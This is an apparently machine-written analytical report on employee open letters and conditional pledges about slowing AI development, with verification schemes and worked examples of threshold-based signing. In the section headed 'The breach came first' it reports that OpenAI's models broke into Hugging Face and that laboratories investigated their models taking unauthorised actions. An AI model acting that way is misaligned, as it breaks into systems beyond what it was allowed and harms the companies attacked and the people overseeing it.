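The effect of wording is clearest in 2023, when two groups sought signatures from much the same field within ten weeks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI. But as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, the letter won hardly any support from the people who ran AI companies.

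The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023, called for no particular action. Its third, fourth and fifth listed signatories are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the three laboratories that would have had to carry out the pause. The milder statement gained these chief executives and kept Bengio, Russell and Mostaque, who had also signed the pause letter.

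Employment, as well as wording, affected who signed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose name comes first on the May list, did not sign the pause letter, partly because he was still at Google when it came out. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise the company until he had left.

Neither the pause letter nor the May statement had a clear effect. No leading laboratory paused after the letter, and Musk had just set up his own AI company. A dozen members of the European Parliament mentioned the letter in April when they called for a summit on AI, although they disagreed with some of its more alarming claims. The British government announced a safety summit a week after the May statement. But political interest was already growing, since the White House had called in the chief executives of leading AI companies on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement.

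The Superintelligence Statement had strong wording and an open list. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It opened with more than 800 names, which did not include any of the chief executives who had signed in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures that autumn, and the Future of Life Institute displayed 134,015 by June 2026.

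That is a large number for a petition, but even if every signatory were American, they would be only 0.04% of the US population. Polls provide much better evidence of public support. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A politician who has seen those figures learns little more about the public from another 50,000 signatures, though the organisers gain 50,000 people they may be able to contact again.

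### Checking 134,015 names, or 267 anonymous ones

The pause letter opened for signatures before its checks were ready. Early copies falsely listed Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said publicly that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the letter. Journalists wrote about the false names, and the organisers had to hold back new signatures while they checked them.

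The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review each name it publishes. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has announced publicly that they signed. At one minute per name, reviewing 134,015 names would take over 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

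The platform behind the Superintelligence Statement therefore asks signatories to check one another. They judge which other signatories are most notable, which decides whose names appear at the top, and whether entries look genuine. For the second task the platform uses a version of a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2016. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and each counts according to how reliable the rater has been:

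score = average of (rater's reliability × rating).

Raters lose reliability when their ratings are far from signatures' final scores. Suppose two people with a reliability of 0.9 rate a signature −1 and someone with a reliability of 0.3 rates it 1. The score is (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = −0.5, lower than the simple average of −0.33, because the dissenter's rating counts for less. This works as long as most raters are honest. A coordinated group that outnumbered the honest raters could set the scores and so appear reliable.

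Crowd checking also requires strangers to see who each signatory is, so it cannot work for an anonymous list. Employees who want to hide their names from a manager have to reveal them to one or two organisers. The organisers can ask for a message from a work email address, which passes through the employer's servers, or for a photograph of a staff badge, which identifies the person if it leaks. In February the organisers confirmed that signatories were current employees and let them withhold their names from the public.

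Signatories have options between giving a full name and signing anonymously. The launch list of *Pacing the Frontier* counts as named several people who gave only one name, such as "Jun" at Google and "Jones" at OpenAI. According to thezvi, an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers thought it was "cooler" to list him as roon. Many AI researchers know that pseudonym better than the real name of almost anyone else on the list. Organisers could let other people sign under established pseudonyms, provided that somebody trustworthy checks who they are.

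The Center for AI Safety reduced its checking by publishing only some names. It listed almost everyone under one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Professional standing mattered more than fame, since the list includes a marketing science director at Meta and some little-known professors. But even a selective list takes work. One supporter who was recruiting signatories complained that no new names had appeared since at least the day before the announcement. Some prominent people in one field had signed but could not find their names, and one of the supporter's contacts said the organisation seemed untrustworthy. The supporter suggested using volunteers for the first few days, because public attention would soon fade.

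### Eleven hundred names before anyone saw the list

*Pacing the Frontier* had gathered most of its signatures before the public first saw it. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder, and Bloomberg reported before the launch that employees were circulating it. The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July. Financial Express later reported 1,293 in *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. In September, Fortune still put the count at just over 1,300.

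About 86% of the people on the August list had signed by launch day. For the February letter, only about a third of the names on 28 February were there in the first reports. The February names may have encouraged more people to sign as they appeared. But the February organisers were also working against the Pentagon's deadline and had no time for weeks of private recruitment, which could also explain the difference. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

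By waiting, the July organisers spared signatories from appearing on a list of only ten names and gave the press chief scientists and a chief executive to write about on the first day. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, later joined them and were on the list by the time it had 1,293 names. Sutskever added a warning that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

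The published order also made the list look more senior than it was. The site puts well-known people first and initially shows only 20 names, so readers have to click to see the software engineers. At least seven of the first twelve people listed, including Amodei, John Schulman and Dawn Song, had already taken a public position by signing the statement on extinction in 2023. The new information in July was mainly about the hundreds of less prominent colleagues who signed with them, and about senior people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

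### What the word "pace" achieved

The organisers asked only for tools, so people could sign without supporting a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Four months after signing, Amodei still regarded a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. None of these people would have been likely to sign the 2023 pause letter.

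The companies could endorse the text for the same reason. Within a day, OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Willison, it also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised around Microsoft four days earlier that listed 235 companies. That letter argued against relying on a few closed models. The two positions are compatible, but tools for slowing the whole frontier would be much harder to apply if anyone could download and modify the models. Signing both commits a company to little if it can do so without changing its plans.

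Careful wording protected signatories less than they may have expected. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the request for tools as a call for a slowdown in both its headline and its summary. Someone who had signed because the letter did not call for a slowdown could read the next day that they had called for one. Before people sign, an organiser should tell them that the press will probably shorten the request and ask whether they would still be comfortable with the shorter version.

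The letter also disappointed people who wanted a stronger one. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours halting superintelligence development, called it "decent by 2024 standards" but far from real candour, according to The AI Daily Brief. Judging by 2023, the chief scientists would not have signed a text that satisfied him.

### The breach came first

About a week before the July letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so almost everything that happened after the letter could be a reaction to the break-in, to the letter or to both.

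The training pauses look mainly like a reaction to the break-in. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic acted partly in response to their employees' concern, but also that they were investigating incidents in which their own models had taken unauthorised actions. By the day after the letter's launch, when thezvi wrote about it, Altman had already said on a podcast that OpenAI had stopped some work, so the letter is unlikely to have been the cause. The employees' concern may still have mattered, since managers would have heard it internally for weeks while the petition circulated.

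Politicians also had their own reasons to act. In June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI with a deadline of 1 August, and Altman was in Washington for meetings that week in any case. The state legislators who called on laboratories to work together in September wrote about AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The clearest link to the letter is the California congressman Ted Lieu, who connected it with his proposed AI kill-switch bill, according to The Next Web. But Lieu had already signed the statement on extinction in 2023, so the letter gave an existing supporter a new argument.

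Amodei, who had signed the letter, used its main phrase as the title of his September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. By then OpenAI had disclosed more about the break-in and Anthropic had disclosed several of its own, so the executives had new reasons to speak that were unrelated to the letter.

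On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he also asked Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous development, and to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. That waiting period is close to what the July signatories had in mind, because it would slow the use of AI to build the next AI. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also called for strict limits.

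The government the July signatories had addressed remained the main obstacle. Wiblin describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing the frontier or to any binding regulation of AI. The Democrats won heavily in November's midterm elections, but they will have 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican votes to reach the 67 required to override a veto. A list of employees at California companies may not persuade those Republicans, and doubling the number of signatories probably wouldn't help.

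### The dispute over what the letters achieved

Supporters say the letters made private concern public, so people could act on knowing what others thought. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the February organisers as wanting to create "shared understanding and solidarity". Schulman's hope for the July letter was that the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The September exchange between the chief executives is at least consistent with that hope.

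Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would take a survey before and after a letter asking employees how many colleagues they thought agreed with it. The best evidence is indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI had both discussed slowing AI before July, and their leaders already knew roughly where the others stood, so ordinary employees probably learned more from the July list than executives did. An engineer at Meta could find dozens of colleagues on it, including the chief scientist, while the company's chief executive was attacking the idea.

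The opposite view is that the letters changed nothing. In July, critics most often complained that employees were asking the government to do something they could do themselves, and some called the letter virtue signalling. The AI Daily Brief notes that the charge of virtue signalling came partly from inside the industry, including from Google DeepMind. In 2024, after current and former OpenAI employees published a letter about their right to warn the public, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter: safeguards staff spoke out when executives lost interest, and the company broke up their team while announcing that its work was now everyone's responsibility.

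The complaint is fair when aimed at the chief executives who signed, because they can delay a model, and some did in the autumn. An engineer who tried this would probably lose their job, and a colleague would take over the work, so the complaint is less fair to them. A critic can still object that 1,134 people could have made a small promise, such as refusing to work on a model that had failed its safety tests, but did not.

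A third group of critics thinks the letters served the companies, because large firms call for rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The Next Web notes that this motive is unproven, though there is some circumstantial evidence for it. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. A predictable system run with government help would suit both companies better than sudden orders from officials.

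The companies' later conduct complicates the charge. A six-week delay costs Anthropic money, and Amodei wants companies to stay liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with new laws. But he also has a commercial reason to be seen as careful. Zvi quotes him as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi suspects that some candidates name such practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Either way, the companies can benefit from a letter that is also right. An organiser who wants to answer the charge could include a request that would disadvantage the signatories' own employers, though fewer executives would sign the letter.

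### Numbers against seniority

In the seven cases, the signatories' seniority seems to have mattered more than their number. A few hundred senior people got the attention of governments in 2023, and the press coverage in July 2026 focused mostly on a dozen signatories. Tens of thousands of signatures from the public did not persuade any laboratory to act.

The seven lists do not establish that senior names cause success. Senior people signed mostly when the text required little of them. No list shows the leaders of rival laboratories demanding that their own companies stop, so we cannot tell whether their names would have made such a demand effective. The OpenAI letter had senior signatures, a huge share of the staff and a believable threat, and any of these might have been decisive.

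A threatened loss to the employer has a slightly better record. Leaving aside the statement on extinction, six letters requested a specific action. The signatories got most of what they wanted in the Maven and OpenAI cases, the only two with such a threat, and not in the other four. If a threat made no difference and two of the six letters succeeded at random, the successes would be those two about one time in 15. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because it is easy to find a feature that separates two cases from four after seeing how they turned out. In both successes, the employer could also act without waiting for a rival or a government.

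The sample is unlikely to be typical either. These letters are famous because they were large, successful or recent. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* mentions another appeal from the same week in February, in which workers told Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances. Over 100 Google AI employees also wrote separately to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Few people will remember either appeal, and letters that collected 12 names and were never published are missing from the sample. Even if the six were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate between 4% and 78%.

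The closest comparison between numbers and seniority comes from two letters at Google on the same subject. The 2018 letter gathered about 4,000 signatures before Google decided not to renew a contract. The 2026 letter had 560 signatures, including more than 20 from senior people, but did not stop the company from negotiating a contract. This is weak evidence that numbers matter more than seniority, because by 2026 the government had become far more willing to punish a refusal and Google had already withdrawn its promise not to work on weapons.

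## Writing a pledge that binds only when enough others join

*Pacing the Frontier* collected more than a thousand signatures before publishing any of them, so nobody had to be one of only a few public signatories. A conditional pledge can write this protection into its terms. It takes effect only if a stated number of other people also sign, and the organiser can keep the names private until then. Economists developed the idea for financial contributions before anyone applied it to signatures.

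### From refunds to signatures

Suppose a filmmaker needs $20,000 for a documentary and asks 1,000 fans for $20 each. In a provision-point scheme, which Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed in 1989, the filmmaker returns all the money if the total falls short. The fans no longer risk paying for a film that never gets made, but they may still not contribute. If the film is worth $30 to each of them, a fan who expects the others to give has $10 to gain by contributing, but one who expects too few to give has nothing to gain, because the filmmaker will return the $20.

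In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed adding a bonus to the refund. If the filmmaker promises to return $21 when the scheme fails, a fan who contributes gains $1 on failure and $10 on success. Contributing is then the best choice whatever the fan expects others to do, and if all the fans understand this, the filmmaker never has to pay the bonus. The argument is weaker if 900 contributions would be enough, because some fans may let the others pay.

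In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) replaces the money with signatures. In his "social assurance contract", people privately sign a fixed text, and an administrator publishes all the names together if enough people sign, or destroys the list if too few do. Cashman's sample text is a letter from university staff that needs 200 signatures. A refund leaves a contributor no worse off, but nobody can make a signatory anonymous again once an employer has seen the name, so the contract has to keep the names private unless enough people sign.

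### Getting past 200 signatures

*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) uses an example of five people to show why an open letter can stop gaining signatures early. One person has already signed. Another will sign if that brings the list to two names, and a third if it brings the list to three. The last two will each sign only if the list reaches five. The letter stops at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth. If both names appeared together, the list would reach five and both people would be satisfied. They could agree to sign at the same time, but one of them might not go through with it. A social assurance contract withholds each signature until it has both, then publishes them together.

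The laboratory of 1,000 researchers has the same problem. Its open drive stopped at 200 signatures because the next group would sign only alongside 300 others. The most cautious potential signatories want 350 others, which makes 351 names including their own. A contract that binds only if at least 351 people sign is therefore acceptable to all 700 people who would ever sign, and if they all do, the published list will have 700 names.

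A lower number is not always easier to reach, as the same invented thresholds show.

| Names needed for publication | Researchers willing to sign on that condition | Share of them who must sign |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | 400 | 75% |
| 351 | 700 | 50% |
| 500 | 700 | 71% |
| 650 | 700 | 93% |

Raising the condition from 301 to 351 requires 50 more signatories but makes 300 more people willing to sign. Raising it above 351 protects no one else and makes the pledge more likely to fail.

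An organiser whose open drive has stalled can still use a conditional contract. If 200 names are public and 500 researchers are waiting, the organiser needs private signatures from 151 of the 500, or 30%. People who join after that can sign openly, because the list is then long enough for everyone.

The organiser could also avoid holding a list by asking all 500 people to add their names at noon on the same day. If each had an independent 50% chance of following through, about 250 names would appear, and the chance of fewer than 151 would be practically zero. But people's reasons for dropping out are rarely independent. A warning from management at eleven o'clock could stop most of them and leave the rest exposed. A contract that binds only when enough people sign removes the risk that others fail to turn up, but it requires a list that somebody could leak.

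### What people must expect before they sign

The calculation shows that 700 people could safely sign, but it doesn't predict that they will. If signing has no drawbacks of its own and the list never leaks, signing never leaves anyone worse off. But as Cashman points out, nobody signing can also be a stable outcome. A researcher who thinks the others won't sign has no reason to sign either.

Even a small burden on signatories makes this worse. If a researcher values being on the published list at v and the burden of signing at c, and p is the chance that her signature leads to publication, she gains by signing only if p × v is greater than c. If signing takes an hour and publication is worth 20 hours to her, p must be above 5%. Tabarrok's bonus would solve this problem, because a payment larger than c if the pledge fails would make signing worthwhile at any p. But opponents could sign hoping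 to collect the bonus, and the payments would leave a record of who had signed. An organiser would probably do better to make signing quick.

Cashman's main model covers when a contract attracts people who would not sign an open letter. In the model, being named harms each person less as the published list grows. Signing the contract has an added disadvantage that signing the open letter does not, whether or not the contract succeeds. The vanguard take part in either, and everyone else has slightly different information about how favourable conditions are. Under this uncertainty, a person on the edge of joining treats every level of turnout among the undecided, from none to all, as equally likely.

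In his example, the vanguard is 20% of the group, and the contract publishes the names once 70% of the group has signed. The harm from being named falls steadily from 1 for a person named alone to 0 when everyone is on the list. The burden of signing is 0.06.

| | Open letter | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Turnouts at which names appear | 20% to 100% | 70% to 100% |
| Average harm at those turnouts | 0.40 | 0.15 |
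| Allowance for the signing cost | 0 | 0.16 |
| Value of speaking out needed to join | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The allowance is larger than 0.06 because people bear the burden every time but benefit only when the contract publishes. It publishes over 30 of the 80 percentage points between the vanguard and full turnout, or 37.5% of the range, so the allowance is 0.06 / 0.375 = 0.16. The contract's advantage is the difference between the two totals, 0.09, and it brings in people who value speaking out at between 0.31 and 0.40.

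The advantage disappears if the signing cost rises to about 0.094. It also disappears if the vanguard already make up 70% of the group, because the contract then protects nobody and only adds the signing cost. The contract does worse than an open letter if the employer can punish each of 700 people as easily as one, because a longer list then gives no extra protection.

The gain can also be modest. In another of Cashman's examples, conditions range from 0 to 1 and the signing cost is only 0.02. People join the open letter when conditions are better than 0.643 and the contract when they are better than 0.618. If all conditions were equally likely, the contract would succeed about 38% of the time and the open letter about 36%.

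The prediction also requires that, in favourable conditions, the vanguard could reach the threshold alone. This gives the most optimistic of the other researchers a reason to sign even if they expect nobody else to follow, and their signing gives slightly less optimistic people a reason too. In the laboratory, the vanguard are only 50 people, and the pledge binds only if 351 sign. Unless something like an alarming incident could make 351 people willing to sign whatever others did, the model does not predict that the 700 will sign. The organiser would have to persuade them by other means, such as a survey showing how many would accept that condition.

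Signatories also have to trust whoever holds the list. Suppose a dishonest organiser would give the employer every name, leaving each person with only the vanguard for protection and a harm of 0.8. With the numbers in Cashman's first example, the contract is better than an open letter only if people are more than 96% sure that the organiser is honest. Someone who values speaking out at 0.35 would have to be more than 98% sure before signing.

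The closest experiment supports the contract's premises more than the contract. Luca Braghieri, Leonardo Bursztyn and Jan Fasnacht asked university students to vote on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. According to Cashman, they found that attaching names to votes discouraged controversial answers, and that students' willingness to reveal their votes depended on how many others agreed. But no employer could fire the students, and they were not promising to do anything.

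### Publishing a verified count

An administrator can also check that each signatory is eligible and then publish only the total. Cashman calls this a credible poll. Unlike an ordinary anonymous poll, it counts people who have signed a particular text and whose identities the administrator has confirmed.

A verified count may be enough if the person reading it can act on it. A manager who learns that 351 of 1,000 researchers have signed a request might change a policy without knowing who they are. A favourable count can also encourage people to act together, as the poll did in Andreoni's colour experiment. But the 351 can't learn from a count whom they could act with, and being counted doesn't commit them to backing the request in public. A count is therefore a poor substitute for names when signatories have to refuse work together.

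Publishing a count could still be a useful step towards publishing names. The administrator could certify that 351 people had signed, then give them a week to confirm that they were ready to be named. That would let them check their legal position, but it would also give the employer time to pressure them. Because a low count could reveal weak support, the administrator should promise beforehand to publish a count only if it reaches a stated minimum.

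### A pledge to stop work at seven laboratories

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge for the staff of frontier laboratories. Signatories would stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees at each laboratory signed. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post does not specify N or K, and its author was not in a position to organise the pledge.

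The laboratories on the draft list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signatures at each one reassures researchers that their own company won't be the only one to lose staff. It also lets any one laboratory block the pledge, much as a single company can under a minimum participation clause. If each of the five American-owned laboratories has an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all five do is 33%. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each have a 30% chance, the chance that all seven do is 3%. According to the proposal, researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of a job. The proposal also raises the question of whether others would still take part without them.

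A single N for every laboratory would also be a different share of each one's workforce. A hundred signatures would be nearly 2% of the people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July, but a much larger share of a small company's staff.

The pledge site would keep names confidential until the condition was met, but it would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, with the laboratories labelled "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. The tallies would warn signatories that a walkout was likely, giving them time to prepare, but would also give their managers time to find replacements or threaten anyone who took part. The labels would probably not hide much, since people in the industry know which of the seven companies have the most outspoken staff.

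After enough people sign a pledge to stop work, each of them still has to stop, whereas signatories to a statement have done everything they agreed to do once the contract publishes it. Cashman treats stopping work as a separate step that the contract does not secure. A researcher who signed with 350 colleagues could find that only 30 of them had stopped, when the employer already had a verified list of everyone who had planned to. Organisers could reduce this danger by scheduling the stoppage to begin within a day or two of publication, and by setting N high enough for it to work even if many people drop out.

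Losing a job could be especially harmful for foreign staff. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some will have since become citizens or permanent residents. If K were three, a researcher on an H-1B visa who lost their job on the first day would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor, which would run out before the stoppage ended. Visa holders might be safer coming to work and doing only safety research, but an employer could dismiss them for that too.

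One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow AI much, because progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that laboratories still seemed to need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might soon be unable to have a major effect. If so, a pledge that needs two years to gather enough signatories could take effect too late.

The same commenter thought the pledge should explicitly require safety work, especially work that makes models' reasoning easier to inspect. That might make it harder for companies to portray signatories as refusing to work, but it would exclude people who would rather take leave. The commenter also estimated that the laboratories they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need staff from xAI. This is a good reason to choose K and the list of laboratories together.

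A failed pledge is less likely to do harm if nobody outside learns how many people signed. One argument is that even a failed pledge would help, because it would show that the industry can't regulate itself, but a company could just as easily cite a public tally of 12 as proof that its staff don't want to slow down.

### Conditional pledges that have run

The best-documented AI example is a pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people promise to come. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the pledge's web page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains that a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the 100,000 required, and 1,896 had signed up to be notified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute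 (MIRI) was still promoting the pledge in August.

Lack of promotion is a better explanation for the low count than fear of being named, which is unlikely to be the cause because people pledge by email and the page shows only the total. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the page's designer wrote that MIRI might campaign hard for the march later. The pledge then had 711 names, and the designer hoped to get it above 1,000 so that visitors would think it might succeed and more would join. By the end of May it had passed 1,000, a gain of only about 350 since that appeal. At that pace, reaching 100,000 would take many decades.

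Commenters on the appeal disagreed about the number. One suggested starting with 10,000, as in Moscow in 2011, where a big rally against electoral fraud led to a larger one. The designer thought a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000 and would use up favours from famous people. Another commenter said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. As in the laboratory, a higher threshold can make more people willing to take part, but the organisers may never be able to recruit 100,000.

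The open date was another problem. One person said that even with a month's notice they would be free on fewer than half of all possible days. Several people also objected to wording that seemed to commit marchers to the organisers' view that superintelligence would kill everyone, and requiring a minimum number of signatories can't resolve that objection.

Academics have tried conditional pledges too. An older boycott of the publisher Elsevier bound each person as soon as they signed. Nearly a decade later, The Taper's *new oa pledge no free view no review* (2020), on a University of Virginia library site, observed that Elsevier seemed to be doing fine and that joining the boycott could badly damage a junior academic's career. A group of junior academics set up Project Free Our Knowledge, which hosts both immediate pledges and pledges that take effect only with enough support.

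Researchers who sign Project Free Our Knowledge's conditional pledges promise to change their behaviour if the project reaches a set level of support in their field. They can stay anonymous until then. Once enough people have joined, the project publishes all the names and tells signatories to act together. One campaign, which began at a neuroscience event in 2021, asks researchers to share their computer code. According to *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023), users set the level of support at which their commitment takes effect.

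Measuring support by field makes sense because a neuroscientist's career depends mostly on other neuroscientists. Each researcher can also share code without waiting for an institution. But a researcher who shares code risks far less than an engineer who refuses to work, so even a successful code-sharing campaign would be little evidence that a pledge to stop training would work.

### Choosing the number and the mix

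The organiser should first choose how many signatures the pledge requires, because this minimum protects people from appearing on a list that is too short. If a survey has asked people how many others would have to join before they would, the organiser can use the answers to make a table like the one for the laboratory and look for the minimum that requires the smallest share of willing people to sign.

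*SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) describes a petition in which each signatory chooses how many names the list must have before theirs can appear on it. One person might accept a list of ten and another want a hundred. The system publishes the largest group in which everyone's number is met. If all 700 potential signatories at the laboratory joined, it would publish 700 names without the organiser having to guess the right threshold. If only the first 200 and 40 of the more cautious people joined, it would publish the 200 and keep the 40 private. An organiser who doesn't want to reveal a small list could add a minimum for the whole petition.

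The number must also allow for people who sign in bad faith. Managers could ask 20 loyal employees to sign the pledge so that the list appears too early, and then have them renounce it. Checking identities doesn't prevent this, because the 20 are real employees. If at most 20 people might do this, a list that needs 351 lasting names should wait for 371. If the 50 vanguard are reliable but up to 10% of the others might renounce the pledge, Cashman's formula gives 50 + (351 − 50) / 0.9, or about 385. The margin is unnecessary if an employer would have to deal with all the original names anyway.

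A pledge can still reach its total without the people it needs. Quotas for particular groups guard against this, and Cashman gives the example of 500 signatures that must include 100 from tenured faculty. A pledge to delay training could require 20 of the 40 people essential to a run. Every quota also gives a small group the power to block the pledge, so an organiser should use one only where the action would fail without that group.

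### Setting a deadline and deciding what to show

A deadline protects people from being bound by a promise they made in different circumstances. It also limits the time in which the list could leak. If the chance of a leak is 1% a month, it is about 3% over three months and 21% over two years. The march has no deadline, but this matters little because its organisers hold only a list of people willing to attend a protest. *The Message or the Messenger?* describes the White House's old petition site, which gave petitions 30 days to collect enough signatures for an official reply. A month may be too short for private recruitment, but three months would probably be enough at one company.

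If the deadline passes without enough signatures, the administrator should destroy the names. In Breuer's system, the people holding the unused parts of the decryption key delete them, so nobody can open the list later.

A public counter can discourage people while the number is small, and it often stays small. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* found that 64% of accepted petitions received fewer than 100 signatures. The employer can also see from the counter when the pledge is close to succeeding. When there are few signatories, the counter can reveal who has joined if it goes up just after someone is seen talking to the organiser.

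Hiding the count avoids those problems but gives people less reason to expect success. The organiser could announce only certified milestones, such as 250 signatures, and say nothing about missed ones. This works only if the organiser doesn't publish the milestones in advance, because people would otherwise notice when one was missed.

Cashman also distinguishes between hiding the names and hiding the campaign. An employer who knows about the pledge and its deadline will know it failed if no list appears. Recruiting only by private invitation can prevent this, but invitations reach fewer people, and a recipient may forward one to a manager.

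### Deciding who holds the names

An independent lawyer or a union could check and store the names. This is simple, but everyone has to trust one party. If people think that party has a 5% chance of leaking the list, it fails the 96% test in Cashman's example. Splitting control among several holders can reduce the risk. Suppose five people each keep part of the key, any three can open the list, and each has an independent 5% chance of betraying the signatories. The chance that three or more betray them is about 0.1%. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the pledge succeeds, the chance that too few are left to open the list is just under 1%.

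Those figures depend on the holders being independent. Breuer thinks the biggest danger is a corrupt organiser who controls many of them and who may have created the petition to identify dissenters. Signatories should therefore be able to see who the holders are, and the organiser should choose holders from institutions that would not all give in to the same employer.

In Breuer's design, the key is split into as many pieces as the petition needs signatures. Each accepted signature releases one piece, and once all the pieces are released, anyone can put the key together and read the names. Separate validators confirm people's identities without learning which petition they are signing. A dishonest validator could still reveal everyone they had checked, and a false identity could release a piece of the key without a real supporter having signed. The design is a proof of concept, and most organisers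 would need specialist help to use anything like it safely.

It also has a weakness. The system rejects duplicate signatures, so a hostile manager could order employees to sign and watch whether a new entry appeared. Anyone whose entry didn't appear would probably have signed already. However, each employee who hadn't signed would add a name to the petition, so a manager who tested everyone would help it succeed. Breuer suggests waiting a random time before adding each signature, which would make the test harder to run.

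### Letting people withdraw

Letting signatories withdraw protects those whose circumstances have changed. The LessWrong proposal would let people revoke their pledges, especially if they leave the laboratory where they signed. Without that rule, a pledge could take effect partly because it counted former employees, who can no longer refuse to work there.

Unlimited withdrawal could let an employer defeat a pledge at the last minute. If 360 people had signed under a condition of 351, the employer would need to frighten only ten of them into withdrawing, perhaps with a threatening email. Breuer's petition doesn't allow withdrawal, and each signature has in any case already released part of the key. This makes the count dependable, but it could leave a researcher whose visa situation has changed unable to withdraw.

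A reasonable compromise is to let people withdraw privately, without giving a reason, until a week before the deadline. The organiser would then remove anyone who has left the company before checking the total. The organiser should also recruit more signatories than the condition requires, because if 10% withdraw, 390 signatures become 351.

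## Checking whether signatories keep their promises

A pledge can reach its required number of signatures and still fail because too few signatories do what they promised. The share who do is the follow-through rate. If an action needs 500 participants and the rate is 60%, the organiser needs 834 signatures (500 / 0.6, rounded up). If broader recruitment lowers the rate to 40%, only about 334 of those 834 signatories will take part, and the organiser will need 1,250 signatures.

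The latest recruits may add fewer participants than the average rate suggests. Suppose an organiser needs 500 participants and has 600 firm supporters, 60% of whom will act. That gives 360 participants, so another 140 must come from people with weaker views. If only 25% of those people act, the organiser needs 560 of them, for a total of 1,160 signatures. Another 234 firm supporters would also have supplied the missing 140 participants.

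Even if the organiser has the follow-through rate right, 834 signatures give only about an even chance of getting 500 participants. About 875 would raise that chance to 95%, if people decided independently. A wrong guess about the rate matters more, because if the true rate were 50%, the organiser would need 1,000 signatures.

A shortfall can also grow. Suppose all 700 potential signatories in the laboratory of 1,000 researchers sign a conditional pledge to stop work. If 60% of them stop on the first day, there are 420 participants, enough for even the most cautious, who wanted 350 others. If 45% stop, there are only 315, so the most cautious go back to work, leaving 180. The people who wanted 300 others then go back, leaving 90. Those who wanted 90 others now have only 89, so they leave too, and 45 people remain. This example assumes that every group follows through at the same rate, and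 that people need as many others to stay out as they needed to sign. Under those assumptions, the stoppage avoids shrinking only if more than half the signatories stop on the first day.

### Two boycotts of scientific journals

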